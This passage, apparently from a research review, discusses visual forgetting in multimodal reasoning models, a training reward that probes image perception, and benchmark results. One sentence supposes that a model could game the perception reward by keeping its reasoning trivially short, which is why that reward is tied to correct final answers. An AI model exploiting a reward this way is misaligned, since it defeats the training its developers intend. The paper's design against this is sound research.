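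Both figures are generous, because the model gets several chances to be right. If it guessed independently among four options at ten stopping points, it would be right at least once 94% of the time. The model's actual answers at successive points are much less independent, but some of the "recoverable" errors are probably lucky guesses. The drop in average accuracy is better evidence, since it also counts answers that improved with more reasoning.

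The paper attributes the drop to "visual forgetting", in which the model gradually relies more on its own text and less on the image. In an example response, attention to the image faded as the reasoning went on. Showing the image again at four positions raised final accuracy by around 1.5 points, and telling the model to look back at the image helped less. Both results support the explanation. However, two of the three models were Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision, whose fine-tuning with images had lowered most of their probe scores in MathLens. Models with better visual training may forget less.

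The researchers then changed the reward to discourage forgetting. During training, they interrupted each response at 20 points and asked the model whether a claim about the image was true. The reward for a response was

*R* = *R*_accuracy + *R*_format + 0.1 × *R*_perception,

where the last term counts only if the final answer is right. *R*_perception is the weighted share of claims judged correctly, with more weight on later points. Without the condition on the final answer, a model could earn the perception reward by keeping its reasoning trivially short.

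The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. Vision-R1 was trained on different data, so a fairer comparison keeps the training the same and varies only the number of claims per response. Accuracy rose as that number increased from zero and levelled off at about 20, which suggests that the new reward itself helped.

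This kind of training could repair integration failures in which a model loses a fact while reasoning, but the paper lacks the text-only control needed to count those failures.

Written facts helped in StateLens, but those responses were short, averaging 18 to 29 tokens with a list of facts and 43 to 59 with a derivation. On the original ChartQA questions, reasoning without training lowered accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.7% when it answered directly, 78.6% when told to reason step by step and 75.1% in its thinking mode, which averaged 1,013 tokens. Forgetting the chart may not explain the whole loss, since some answers may have been in the wrong form or cut off by the length limit.
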